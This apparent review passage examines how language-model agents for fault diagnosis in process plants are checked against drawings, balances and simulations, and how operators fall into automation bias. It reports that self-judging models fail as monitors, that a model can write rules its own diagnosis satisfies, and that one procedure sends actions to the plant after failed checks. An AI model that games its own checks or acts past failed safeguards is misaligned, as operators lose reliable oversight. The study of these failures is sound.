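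Software can do this lookup. *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (2026) describes ChatP&ID, which stores a piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID) as a graph that a language model can query. The digital twin in *From Detection to Action* (2026) keeps P&IDs, operating limits and cause-and-effect tables together for agents to use.

A P&ID shows only an outline of the control system, through which many disturbances travel. In *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, Fu and Gabriel (2026) of GE Vernova describe a graph they built of the control logic itself. Two gas power plants that don't allow plant data to leave the site use the assistant to investigate alarms and emergency shutdowns. The logic consists of small function blocks, such as comparators and timers, and signals that carry values between them. One gas turbine's controller has 28,189 blocks and 29,721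 signals. The software traces the connections back from a shutdown signal and lists the conditions that could have produced it.

Fu and Gabriel replayed a shutdown from October 2025 that involved a compressor bleed valve. The trace led to a block with the equation

trip = (A or D) and (not B) and C

where A means that the valve's position differs from its command, D holds an earlier trip signal in place, and B and C describe the state of the turbine. The trace can't show which of these conditions occurred, so another program looked up the recorded values. The command had fallen from 100 to 40 while the position reading stayed near 97, and Fu and Gabriel conclude that the valve had not moved. That is the likeliest explanation, but a stuck position sensor would leave the same two readings. A flow or temperature measurement in the bleed line could separate the two.

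Fixed graph queries can retrieve the evidence for a check, so a language model doesn't need to plan the search. In an earlier version, an agent chose the queries. On 40 test questions, another language model gave the agent's answers an average score of 85%, compared with 94% for answers based on fixed queries. The agent was also harder to rely on because the evidence it retrieved overlapped by only 61% on average between runs on the same question, while the fixed queries always retrieved the same evidence.

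The search stops after ten steps or 150 items and records that it was cut short. An agent that overlooks this note could rule out a candidate cause because the software found no path, even though one exists beyond the search limit. *Diviner* (2026), a study of faults in large computing systems, similarly states that a query timeout or partial answer is not evidence that a symptom is absent.

In most plants, the bigger problem is that too many paths exist, because recycle streams and control loops connect nearly everything, often in both directions. In one standard fault of the Tennessee Eastman Process, the composition of a mixed feed changes and the control system adjusts the separate flow of feed A to compensate. According to *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026), researchers often name feed A as the root cause. A path check would accept this mistake,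 because feed A does affect the reactor.

The drawing also doesn't show the state of the plant on the day of an incident. At Milford Haven, the P&ID would have shown a way out of the overfilling vessel, but the valve on it was shut. The P&ID may omit other influences, such as a shared power supply, compressed air for the instruments or the weather.

### Do the directions of change agree?

A signed directed graph marks each arrow with a plus if the two variables move in the same direction and a minus if they move in opposite directions. Multiplying the signs along a path predicts the direction of the effect. More feed raises a tank's level (+) and more outflow lowers it (−), so the level should rise when the feed rises. The level does rise, so the agent's claim passes this check too.

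The sign check takes almost no effort and would have caught some of the errors in earlier tests. For example, GPT-4o named a loss of feed A as the cause when the flow of feed A was up by 44%. In the bleed-valve equation, condition B has a path to the trip signal, but the "not" makes the path's sign negative. A claim that the trip occurred because B became true therefore passes the path check but fails the sign check.

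The signs are useful only if the signal names are interpreted correctly. The power-plant assistant explained condition C as a "high-temperature condition", apparently from the letters HT in the signal's name, L14HT. In the standard numbering of electrical devices, 14 stands for an underspeed device, so C is probably a speed signal. The software had retrieved the logic correctly, but an engineer who relied on the explanation might have looked for a temperature problem.

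Control loops weaken the sign check. Warmer feed entering a reactor raises the temperature directly (a plus sign) but lowers it through the controller and the cooling valve (a minus sign), so the net direction depends on the strengths of the two effects. The software then has to accept any direction for the temperature and test the valve instead. It can reject fewer wrong claims with each such exception.

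A sign check can also reject a correct conclusion. When a boiler has to deliver more steam, the pressure in its drum drops and the steam bubbles in the water swell. The water level rises briefly, even though more water is leaving as steam. If the software tests the sign at that moment, it will rule out the true cause, so each expected sign needs to specify when it applies.

Checking only the signs of changes also ignores their size. If the tank's feed really exceeded its outflow by 1.0 m³/h, the level would rise by 0.5 m an hour, ten times as fast as it does.

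### Does the timing fit?

A cause has to come before its effect by a delay that is consistent with the equipment. Engineers can estimate many delays from the dimensions of the plant. A pipe 100 m long and 10 cm wide holds 0.79 m³ of liquid, so at 9 m³/h a change in temperature or composition takes about five minutes to reach the far end. A change in flow reaches the far end almost at once, because the pipe is already full. An agent that uses a single delay for each pipe will therefore get one of these delays wrong.

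Alarm times are a poor guide to when a variable began to change. A variable with narrow alarm limits can trigger the first alarm even if it was one of the last to change. Recording systems may also run on different clocks, and readings taken every three minutes can't show the order of two events one minute apart.

Timing sometimes helps separate sensor faults from process faults. When the pressure sensor in the acetone plant began to read too low, the squared prediction error, which measures how far the readings depart from their usual correlations, confirmed an anomaly within a minute. Hotelling's T², which measures how far the plant has moved along familiar patterns, responded strongly only after about 47 minutes. By then the controller had acted on the false reading and disturbed the process itself. This is one simulated fault, but the same sequence is plausible for any sensor that a controller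 uses.

A timing check can rule out events that happened too late to cause the disturbance, but it is poor at confirming that an earlier event caused it. Operators change many setpoints on a busy shift, and any change made shortly before the disturbance will pass. In the tank, the level should respond as soon as the feed changes, so if both trends turned at about the same time, the agent's claim passes this third check.

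### Do the mass and energy balances close?

Liquid that enters the tank must either leave it or raise the level. As long as its density stays constant, the gap in the balance is

r = F_in − F_out − A × (dL/dt) = 10.0 − 9.0 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9 m³/h

where F_in and F_out are the measured flows, A is the cross-section and L the level. The readings therefore leave 0.9 m³/h unaccounted for. If the standard error is 0.1 m³/h for each flow and 0.02 m/h for the level trend, the standard error of the gap is

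√(0.1² + 0.1² + (2 × 0.02)²) ≈ 0.15 m³/h

The gap is about six times that size, so independent random errors would produce it in about one in a billion cases. A rising feed can't account for these readings on its own. The feed meter may be reading too high, the outlet meter may be reading too low, or liquid may be leaking out.

This result depends on standard errors that include calibration error as well as the random noise that averaging can remove. If the flow meters were accurate only to 0.5 m³/h, the same gap would be 1.3 standard errors, too small to prove anything.

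Engineers have a standard method for readings that don't add up, called data reconciliation. It adjusts all the measurements until the balance closes, while keeping the sum

Σ (adjustment / standard error)²

as small as possible. For the tank this gives a feed of 9.58 m³/h, an outflow of 9.42 m³/h and a level rise of 0.083 m/h. That is a sensible compromise if every instrument is slightly off. If one meter is off by 0.9 m³/h, reconciliation corrects half of its error and spoils the reading of the other meter. A test of the individual adjustments doesn't help either, because with a single balance all three come out equally suspicious. It is the problem of the two thermometers again, and another measurement solves it. If a balance around the vessel upstream, which uses the same feed meter, is also off by 0.9 m³/h, the meter is the likely culprit. If the upstream balance closes, engineers should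 look for a leak or a faulty outlet meter.

Component and energy balances provide more such tests. In normal operation, Vyas and Mercangöz's plant converts 70% of its 100 kmol/h of isopropanol, producing 70 kmol/h of acetone. The distillation column's top product carries away 69.0 kmol/h of acetone and its bottom product 1.1 kmol/h, so the acetone balance closes to within rounding. If the total flows still balanced but the acetone did not, a faulty analyser or a wrong assumed conversion would be a more likely explanation than a leak. Similarly, PRO-AID's heat balance revealed a faulty thermometer in a sodium loop.

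A material balance can't detect a fault that conserves material. If a sticking valve lets in too much feed, all the liquid is still accounted for. Instrument errors can also cancel out. If the tank's inlet and outlet flow meters both read 5% too high, the resulting error in the balance is only 5% of the small difference between the flows.

Many plants lack the equations or the meters for a full set of balances. *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (Zong, Jia and He, 2026) proposes a substitute. Before the system goes into operation, a language model reads the plant's list of variables and describes how each one is measured, what it does in the process and whether it is derived from other readings. These descriptions help the software choose which other variables to check a given measurement against. Two readings from the same instrument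 would agree even when both are wrong, so their correlation is no evidence that either is correct. In operation, the software runs without the language model. It estimates each measurement from other variables and earlier readings, and moves the measured value towards the estimate if the two conflict.

Zong and colleagues tested the correction on forecasts of a steel ladle's temperature, the density of mining slurry and the concentration of penicillin in a simulated fermenter. Across eight forecasting models, it reduced the average error by 31% on the original test data and by 80% after the researchers falsified some readings. In one penicillin run with a false reading for the vessel's volume, the correction removed nearly two thirds of the false offset.

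The language model's contribution is harder to judge. When Zong and colleagues assigned the descriptions to the wrong variables, the penicillin forecasts still kept between 25% and 82% of the improvement, depending on the forecasting model and the test. Part of the benefit evidently comes from the numerical method, although correct descriptions did better in every comparison.

This kind of correction poses a risk for diagnosis that forecasting scores don't measure. A small leak can make one reading conflict with the rest, just as a sensor error does, and the software might then correct the reading and remove the only sign of the leak. The software also leaves readings alone when many of them shift together, because it assumes the process has changed, so it would miss a fault in a power supply that many instruments share. An agent should therefore receive the original reading as well as the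 corrected one.

### Does the claim fit the cause-and-effect tables and hazard studies?

Plants keep records of what their engineers expect to go wrong. A cause-and-effect table lists the conditions that the control and safety systems detect and the response to each, such as closing a valve. In a hazard study, a team goes through the plant one pipe or vessel at a time. For each, the team considers deviations such as no flow, reverse flow or high pressure, and records possible causes, consequences and safeguards.

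These documents can list possible causes that the agent has missed. A hazard study of the tank would probably list an open drain valve as a way to lose liquid. They also show what else should have happened if a conclusion is correct. Suppose an agent concludes that the pressure in a reactor has exceeded the limit at which an interlock cuts the heating, but the heating is still on. Either the conclusion is wrong or the interlock has not worked, and the second possibility is more urgent than the original question.

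A cause's absence from the hazard-study tables is weak evidence against it. Hazard studies concentrate on events with serious consequences and usually consider one failure at a time, so they may omit a slowly fouling sensor that spoils product quality.

Writing and updating the tables takes a lot of manual work. In *Automating Cause–Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, Vyas, Gill and Mercangöz (2026) generate them for a plant that mixes and bottles liquids. Engineers write general fault patterns, such as a partly open inlet valve making a tank fill more slowly, and software applies each pattern to the plant's equipment. A fixed query then collects the equipment, fault, symptom, cause, protective action and operating mode into rows. GPT-4o mini turns each row into an explanation for operators and a formal rule that a program can check.

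The system produced 15 rows covering eight faults. All the rules had valid syntax and referred only to items in the knowledge graph, and none contradicted another. These properties are useful, but they don't show that a rule is true. If an engineer links a symptom to the wrong fault in a pattern, the table, the explanation and the rule will all contain the same mistake. Vyas and colleagues describe the consistency among the three as "guaranteed by construction", which is a reason not to treat them as independent confirmation.

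The query also starts from the protective actions, so a fault with no defined action would produce no row. An agent that used the table as a list of possible causes would never consider that fault. All eight faults in the test had an action.

### Does a simulation of the fault reproduce the readings?

With a good simulation, engineers can introduce the suspected fault and compare the result with the real plant. A common measure of the mismatch is

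J = Σ ((measured − simulated) / standard error)²

A simulation of the tank with a feed of 10.0 m³/h and an outflow of 9.0 m³/h gives a level rise of 0.5 m an hour. The measured rise of 0.05 m an hour is 22 standard errors away, so the agent's explanation fails. The balance gave a gap of only six standard errors because it allowed for errors in the flow meters, while this simulation treats their readings as exact. Simulating a leak of 0.9 m³/h reproduces the readings, but so does simulating a feed meter that reads 0.9 m³/h too high.

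The size of the leak was chosen to make the simulation match the readings. Engineers rarely know how severe a fault is or when it began, and if they adjust both until the simulation matches, several wrong faults may also match. A fair comparison allows the same freedom to adjust these values for every candidate fault, then tests each candidate on readings that weren't used in the fitting.

An agent can also check fault hypotheses against a model that simulates the plant's normal dynamics, as AgentRCA does in *Agentic root cause analysis through evidence-grounded reasoning* (Wei and Fink, 2026). Most plants lack recordings of faults, but building this model doesn't require them. For the tank, the model is the balance. If the balance doesn't close, that shows which relation has broken down, but not whether the cause is a leak or a faulty meter, since both break the same relation.

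*AgenticTwin* (2026) uses a digital twin to detect anomalies, which language-model agents then explain using a knowledge base. Other published tests use the twin to try out corrective actions, and they are weaker evidence about diagnosis than they may appear. Gill and colleagues simulated a clogged pipe in a module that mixes three liquids. GPT-4o proposed valve and pump settings, and a program tried them on the twin before they went to the plant, which was also simulated. Given a plain-text description of the module, GPT-4o got all 15 expected actions right after one request for a revision. It got 14 right with a state diagram and the P&ID, and 12 with the simulation's source code. However, the published procedure gives the model the type of fault, so the model may not have had to diagnose anything. Worryingly, the procedure also sends the latest action to the plant after the maximum number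 of failed attempts, although the accompanying text says that a safety system or a person should take over.

Vyas and Mercangöz compared an unchecked agent with one whose proposals were tested on a twin, during a leak from the drum below the condenser. The unchecked agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drew liquid out faster, and the plant stopped about 23 minutes into the run instead of 46. The agent whose proposals went through a 30-minute simulation reduced production instead and kept the plant running until the leak ended.

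The twin in that test was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including the leak. In a real plant, someone would have to diagnose the leak correctly before adding it to the twin. If they added a biased level sensor instead, the twin would predict the effects of each action for the wrong fault, and its predictions would look just as precise.

### Which field measurement would separate the remaining causes?

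The desk work on the tank is now finished. Three explanations remain, and the next step is to find measurements that can distinguish between them.

| Remaining cause | Portable meter on the feed pipe | Level with both valves shut |
|---|---|---|
| Feed meter reads 0.9 m³/h too high | 9.1 m³/h | Steady |
| Tank leaks 0.9 m³/h | 10.0 m³/h | Falls 0.45 m an hour |
| Outlet meter reads 0.9 m³/h too low | 10.0 m³/h | Steady |

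A portable meter accurate to 0.2 m³/h can distinguish 9.1 from 10.0 m³/h. Shutting the valves interrupts production, but 20 minutes would be enough for a leak to lower the level by 15 cm. Before either test, a technician should walk round the tank, because a leak of 0.9 m³/h puts out 15 litres a minute and would be hard to miss on the floor, although a leak into a drain could go unseen. The shut-valve test would not detect a leak from the pipe between the feed meter and the tank's inlet valve, and the two test results together would then wrongly suggest that the outlet meter is faulty.

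The answer changes what the operators should do. If the feed meter is wrong, the feed may never have risen, and cutting it would be a mistake. If the tank is leaking, the feed may have risen to 10.0 m³/h, with nearly all of the extra liquid escaping. The agent would then be right about the feed but would have missed the leak, which is the dangerous part.

An agent can help choose the measurement. Vyas and Mercangöz instruct their diagnostic model to list the evidence for and against each candidate cause and to suggest checks that an operator could use to tell the candidates apart. A check is useful only if its expected result differs between candidates, so a suggestion like "inspect the feed system" is too vague. The agent can show the expected results in a table like the one above.

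### Which document should engineers believe?

All of these checks assume that the drawings and tables describe the plant as it is. That assumption easily fails, as Fu and Gabriel found. They first built their graph from a 6,979-page printout of the control logic, the document that engineers at the plants usually exchange. A vision-language model, which can read images, extracted the connections page by page, and the results for single pages looked plausible.

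Over the whole document, only 51% of the extracted connections were correct. About two thirds of the pages weren't diagrams, but the model still reported components on them. Connections that ran from one page to the next were lost. The labels on the printout also didn't always match the controller's names, so even a perfect reading would have left conflicts. An earlier trial on 100 pages gave little indication of these problems, because 75% of the equations were correct there, compared with 36% in the full document. The later stages didn't check the connections again, so the errors carried over into every trace and explanation.

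The team then learned from the controls engineers that the software they use to write the logic can export it as a table, which took less than ten seconds to load. The printout was only a picture of that source, so Fu and Gabriel gave the export precedence over it. Names could still be ambiguous. One block name occurs in more than 150 places in the controller, so the assistant now asks the engineer which one they mean instead of choosing one.

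No single document has authority over everything:

| Question | Best source | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What does the controller do? | Export from the control system | Engineers have changed the logic since the export |
| How are the pipes connected? | P&ID confirmed by a walk through the plant | Temporary hoses, shut hand valves |
| What is the instrument measuring? | Instrument records and the instrument itself | A replacement with another range or position |
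| What happened during the event? | Recorded plant data | Faulty sensors, gaps, unsynchronised clocks |

Out-of-date documents are harder to notice than conflicting ones, because a search of an old graph still gives a precise and repeatable answer. Fu and Gabriel's procedure is to build a new version of the graph from a new export after the control logic changes, without mixing records from different revisions. Engineers investigating an older event need the version that was in force at the time, because the current one may contain a correction made in response to that event.

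Fu and Gabriel show how to limit the risk of an outdated document misleading a diagnosis, but they report no case where this happened, so their work does not show how common the problem is. Zong and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own method. If the documents describe an instrument wrongly, the software may rely on the wrong reference, so they recommend comparing the descriptions with field records.

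### Consistent is not the same as true

A conclusion that passes every check is compatible with what the engineers know and have measured, but so is any other cause that predicts the same readings, including causes nobody has thought of. The leak and the faulty feed meter fit the readings equally well until someone took a new measurement.

How much a pass is worth depends on how often wrong conclusions also pass. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time and the checks pass 95% of its correct conclusions. If they also pass 30% of the wrong ones, a conclusion that passes is right with probability

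0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30) ≈ 0.83

If the rules pass 90% of the wrong conclusions, the result is 0.61, hardly better than no check. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters who writes the rule. A model that wrongly treats every falling level as a leak may diagnose a leak and then write the rule "if the level falls, suspect a leak", which the diagnosis will satisfy. Nearly all conclusions based on this mistake will pass.

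Vyas and Mercangöz compared a judge of this kind with other checks on proposed actions. The judge was a second call to the same model. The written rules required each action to cite recorded evidence and follow the plant's procedures, and the model's own statement about the cause did not count as evidence. The table shows how many of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. Without an agent, 18 did.

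| Model | No check | Same model as judge | Simulation | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions only at new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 |

The judge made results somewhat worse in two rows and made little or no difference in the others. The rules helped GPT-5 nano and Llama 3.2, but not the other two models. Each scenario ran only once per combination, so a difference of one or two stops could be chance. The form the rules required may itself have guided the smallest model towards better actions. All four models are also small. Still, the results give no reason to count a model's approval of its own proposal as a check. *Diviner* cites earlier research which found that models can become less accurate when they try to correct themselves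 without new outside evidence.

Rules from another source have gaps of their own. In a separate test with deliberately unacceptable proposals, the written rules blocked 12 of 20.

Developers can make a check more independent by deciding in advance what will count as evidence. In *Agentic4PDM*, a system for faults in bearings and motors (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a language model must commit to a set of measurements before it sees any results. Ordinary software then tries each measurement on recordings with known faults. If the measurement does well there, its result may count as support for a diagnosis; otherwise the model may use it only as a hint. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which concerns faults in self-driving heavy vehicles, limits the influence of any cause suggested by the person reporting an incident. Only one of several language-model analysts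 sees the suggestion.

Engineers at a plant can also measure how often wrong explanations pass the checks. They can take past disturbances with known causes, write several plausible wrong explanations for each, and count how many pass.

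## Do operators notice when the agent is wrong?

Checks against balances, drawings and trends protect a plant only if someone carries them out before acting on the agent's diagnosis. Many designs leave these checks to the control-room operator. Experiments give little reason to rely on operators for this, because people often accept a wrong diagnosis even when they could open the contradicting readings with one click.

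The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias, a term from psychology, as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It can lead people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the software hasn't reported.

### Wrong diagnoses in simulated process control

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch trained 56 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system. The system developed faults such as a blocked valve or a defective sensor, and the students had to order the right repair. A quarter of them worked unaided. The others had a program that named the cause of each fault, and for some of them it also recommended the response or carried it out once they agreed. The program was right 18 times in a row and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

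Of the 42 students with the program, 18 ordered the wrong repair (43%, with a plausible range of 29% to 58%), while 13 of the 14 students without it diagnosed the same fault correctly. The researchers had warned everyone with the program that it was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The 18 spent no longer on each reading than they had when the program was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suspect that some of the students looked at the numbers without taking them in. A plant therefore can't treat a log showing that the operator opened the right trends as proof that the operator really checked the diagnosis.

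Convenience also affected how carefully people checked. With the program, the students took 21 to 29 seconds on average to order a repair. The fastest group's program would also carry out the response, although its diagnoses were the same as everyone else's. For the most complicated faults, this group skipped more of the steps needed to confirm the diagnosis.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an earlier experiment on the same kind of simulator, in which 74% of 23 students followed a wrong diagnosis. Here, most of those who followed it had not checked all the relevant readings. On the faults before the wrong diagnosis, they had checked 49% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 89% for the students who caught the error.

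Bahner and colleagues also tested a remedy. For half of the students, the program failed to report two faults during training. In the test, 18% of these students missed the first unreported fault, compared with 80% of the others. The training made no difference to how many students followed the wrong diagnosis. Earlier work by the same group had found that people checked diagnoses more thoroughly if they had seen wrong ones in training. Operator training should therefore include cases where the agent names the wrong cause, as well as cases where it misses an alarm.

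### Alarm floods, interruptions and lost practice

Operators rarely have only a single fault to attend to. *Influence of Interruptions on the Diagnosis Task Performance* (Pan, Yang and colleagues) reports that digital control rooms in nuclear plants increasingly expose operators to multitasking and interruptions. Reading an agent's report can add to their workload.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested decision support for operators of a simulated formaldehyde plant. The study divided 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups. The first group had an ordinary alarm list, and the second had prioritised alarms. The third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had all of this plus software that detected the fault early and listed the recovery steps. This software combined a probabilistic model with a trained controller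 and didn't use a language model.

In two scenarios without an alarm flood, participants with the software reacted and recovered faster than those with procedures alone. In the third, a cooling failure set off a flood of alarms, and the only significant difference was that participants with the software acknowledged more alarms. During the flood, the group with prioritised alarms made fewer errors than the group with the ordinary list, so prioritising seemed to help. Amazu and colleagues made dozens of comparisons, so a result of this size could be due to chance, but it is still a reason to fix the alarm system before adding an agent to it.

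*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 participants with and without the software on the same simulator, probably including many of the same people. Those with the software reported a lower workload but scored lower on situational awareness, their grasp of what the plant was doing. (The abstract reports an increase in situational awareness, which doesn't match the paper's comparison of the groups.) The plant recovered about equally well in both groups. Abbas and colleagues treated the software's advice as optimal, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have noticed bad advice.

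Operators who leave diagnosis to an agent may also lose the skill to question it, but the evidence for this is thin. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, the students went back to working unaided after two hours with the program, and they diagnosed faults as accurately as before and somewhat faster. The only skill that declined was keeping the oxygen level in range by hand, and only in the group whose program had carried out the responses. But two hours is far too short to show how a year of relying on an agent affects someone who used to diagnose faults every week.

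### Recent experiments with AI advice

Much of the recent evidence on wrong AI advice comes from medicine, where experts also have to infer a cause from incomplete signs. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer 16 questions each about skin diseases. For each question, the physicians recorded their own answer, saw a language-model assistant's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and then gave a final answer.

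With the assistant, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. However, the published counts imply that the assistant alone was right in 87.5% of cases, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024), a review of studies from many fields, also found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Kim's language models had the same problem when given a specialist's advice.

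The cited sources made a large difference when the assistant was wrong and the physician had been right:

| Physician's view of the sources | Cases | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the assistant's answer | 23 | 35% |
| None supports it | 25 | 92% |

Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, so some of this gap may come from questions on which the wrong answer was more convincing. Even so, diagnostic agents could mislead operators in a similar way. When a level sensor is drifting, an agent's report can cite a real trend that seems to support a different cause, and the citation may persuade an operator who had suspected the sensor.

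More explanation doesn't necessarily help people tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials, and the richest interface split its advice into sources and explained it. With that interface, people accepted right advice more often than with a single combined recommendation (77.4% vs. 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% vs. 43.8%). This shift helps overall if the AI is usually right. If it also occurred with an agent that was right less than about 47% of the time, it would do more harm than good. Several of the agents tested on industrial faults are below that level.

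Bansal and colleagues reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept AI advice whether or not it was right. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed wrong recommendations from an aid that suggested manoeuvres in 61% of cases when the aid was transparent and 51% when it wasn't. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that transparency helped. None of these studies involved a process plant.

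Experienced operators may notice an agent's errors more often than students or volunteers do. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that found strong bias used online workers with no stake in the result. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) fits this pattern, though its tasks also differed. Misleading advice lowered accuracy from 51% to 34% when non-experts judged art, but only from 51% to 44% in a professional dermatology task.

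But expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. An agent that does well in its first month at a plant would build trust in much the same way as those first ten suggestions.

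### What engineers made of an agent's reports

*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment. Westermo tests its devices every night, and when a test fails, engineers search the logs of several devices for the reason. In the trial, an agent based on GPT-5.4 searched the logs and wrote a report with the likely root cause, a confidence value, the log entries it relied on, its reasoning, next steps, assumptions and limitations. Six practitioners rated reports on two real failures, then discussed them for 80 minutes.

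Operators valued the cited log entries most, because these gave them a place to start even when they rejected the proposed cause, although wrong timestamps sometimes made an entry hard to find. They also liked the suggested next steps, which showed how the agent had interpreted the failure. Understandably, they found the confidence value hard to interpret, since nobody had compared it with how often the agent was right. They still wanted any low or medium value to appear early in the report.

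The practitioners thought the reasoning, assumptions and limitations could be hidden until the operator opens them. This would make the reports shorter, but it could make errors harder to catch. If an agent has assumed that a level sensor works, the whole diagnosis may depend on that assumption, and an operator in a hurry won't open a folded section to find it. A better rule might be to hide routine assumptions and show any that would change the diagnosis if false.

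One participant said that a wrong report can still mislead a reader who has put it aside. If the agent says that something looks normal, "then you might not even think about looking there." Asking operators to approve or reject the named cause would not catch this error, because it lies in what the agent has ruled out.

The trial does not show whether the reports made engineers faster or more accurate, because Jansson and colleagues had no independently confirmed cause for either failure and did not time engineers working without the agent. A single agent took about 40 seconds to produce a report and a team of agents took about 130, with no consistent difference in the ratings. These times do not include reading and checking the report.

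In *ARGUS* (2026), six engineers who used a root-cause agent for cloud systems had similar complaints about its confidence label, the length of its output and its suggested fixes. They also checked every command before running it, but engineers may be more careful than usual when they know they are being studied.

### Ways to present a conclusion

A developer can change what the operator sees without changing the agent. The table compares the main options.

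| Presentation | Evidence so far | Tried with wrong advice? |
|---|---|---|
| One named cause | 43% of students followed a wrong one (Manzey and colleagues) | Yes |
| Ranked list of causes | None from the experiments above | No |
| Supporting evidence | Helped physicians when the advice was right, and may have misled them when it was wrong (Chanda and colleagues) | Yes |
| Evidence for and against | None from the experiments above | No |
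| Links to trends and drawings | Engineers asked for direct links to the logs (Jansson and colleagues) | No |
| A stated next check | Engineers found it useful (Jansson and colleagues) | No |
| Own diagnosis recorded first | Physicians still gave up a right answer in 17 of 48 cases of wrong advice (Chanda and colleagues) | Yes, but with no comparison group |

In Vyas and Mercangöz's tests on the acetone plant, a ranked list of three causes would always have included a true fault, while a single named cause would sometimes have missed it. But the operator then has to work out which of the three is right, and if the list doesn't say what to check next, most people will probably just try the first entry.

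*5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety* (Shah, 2026) recommends giving reviewers the evidence behind an agent's findings to guard against automation bias. The physicians' results suggest that supporting evidence alone can increase that bias. Showing evidence against the diagnosis as well is a plausible remedy, provided the agent has looked for it.

Recording the operator's own diagnosis first lets the plant measure how often its operators are right without help, even if doing so doesn't reduce bias. It takes time, though, so it makes more sense for a slow sensor drift than for a sudden pump failure.

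The agent could also stay silent when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with hospital clinicians diagnosing the causes of respiratory failure. Withholding uncertain advice reduced the harm from wrong advice overall, but the clinicians missed more conditions. Operators might similarly take an agent's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, so the screen should state that the agent has reached no conclusion.

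### Unaided operators are wrong too

Operators also misdiagnose faults on their own, and good advice prevents many of these errors, so the evidence above doesn't show that a plant is better off without an agent. Abbas and colleagues cite an experiment on nuclear plant procedures in which decision support cut both errors and decision time by 25% among 32 graduate students.

Manzey and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how good an aid has to be. Students with the program were right almost every time it was right, and 57% of them rejected its wrong diagnosis. Unaided students were right about 91% of the time over the same period. If everyone who rejects a wrong diagnosis then finds the right cause, an aid with accuracy p breaks even when

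p + 0.57(1 − p) = 0.91

which gives p ≈ 0.79. An aid that was right more often than that would have reduced the total number of errors, despite automation bias. The program in the experiment was right 18 times out of 19, so it did.

Real faults are often harder to diagnose than the simulated ones. If unaided operators are right only 70% of the time, and those who reject a wrong diagnosis also find the right cause only 70% of the time, the break-even accuracy falls to about 50%. Both calculations assume that operators keep rejecting wrong advice at the same rate, but they would probably trust an aid less after a few errors. The calculations also count all errors as equal. Different operators tend to make different mistakes, so a colleague or the next shift may notice one, but an agent can give every shift the same wrong diagnosis.

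An experiment with experienced operators on a simulator of their own plant would settle the question. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) is a useful model from emergency medicine. Its participants handled some cases without support, some with AI-organised information, and some with both information and recommendations, a quarter of which were wrong. A plant version would randomly assign operators to work without the agent, with the agent's evidence but no diagnosis, or with both. It would use the agent's own past errors, because invented ones may be easier to spot, and include false alarms and an alarm flood. The researchers would record each operator's diagnosis, the time to the first correct action, and any harmful action. They would also score the agent alone.

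A test of whether operators notice the agent's errors needs many operators, since anyone who has just caught one error will be on guard for the next. The test should also include good, mediocre and poor performance from the agent, as researchers quoted in Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) argue for when testing people and algorithms together. If operators who see only the evidence do nearly as well as those who also see the agent's diagnosis when it is right, and much better when it is wrong, the plant should hide the diagnosis until the operator has made one.

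## What should a plant establish before relying on an agent?

Several companies already sell agents for control rooms, so plants have to decide whether to rely on one before anyone has tested how experienced operators respond to its mistakes.

### What is on sale in late 2026

Honeywell (2026) introduced its Experion Cognition platform in June, after a live trial at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. The platform runs within Honeywell's control system, is meant to detect abnormal situations early, and makes both recommendations and automated decisions. Honeywell expects it to let each operator oversee more of the plant, and planned to start selling it in the third quarter of 2026.

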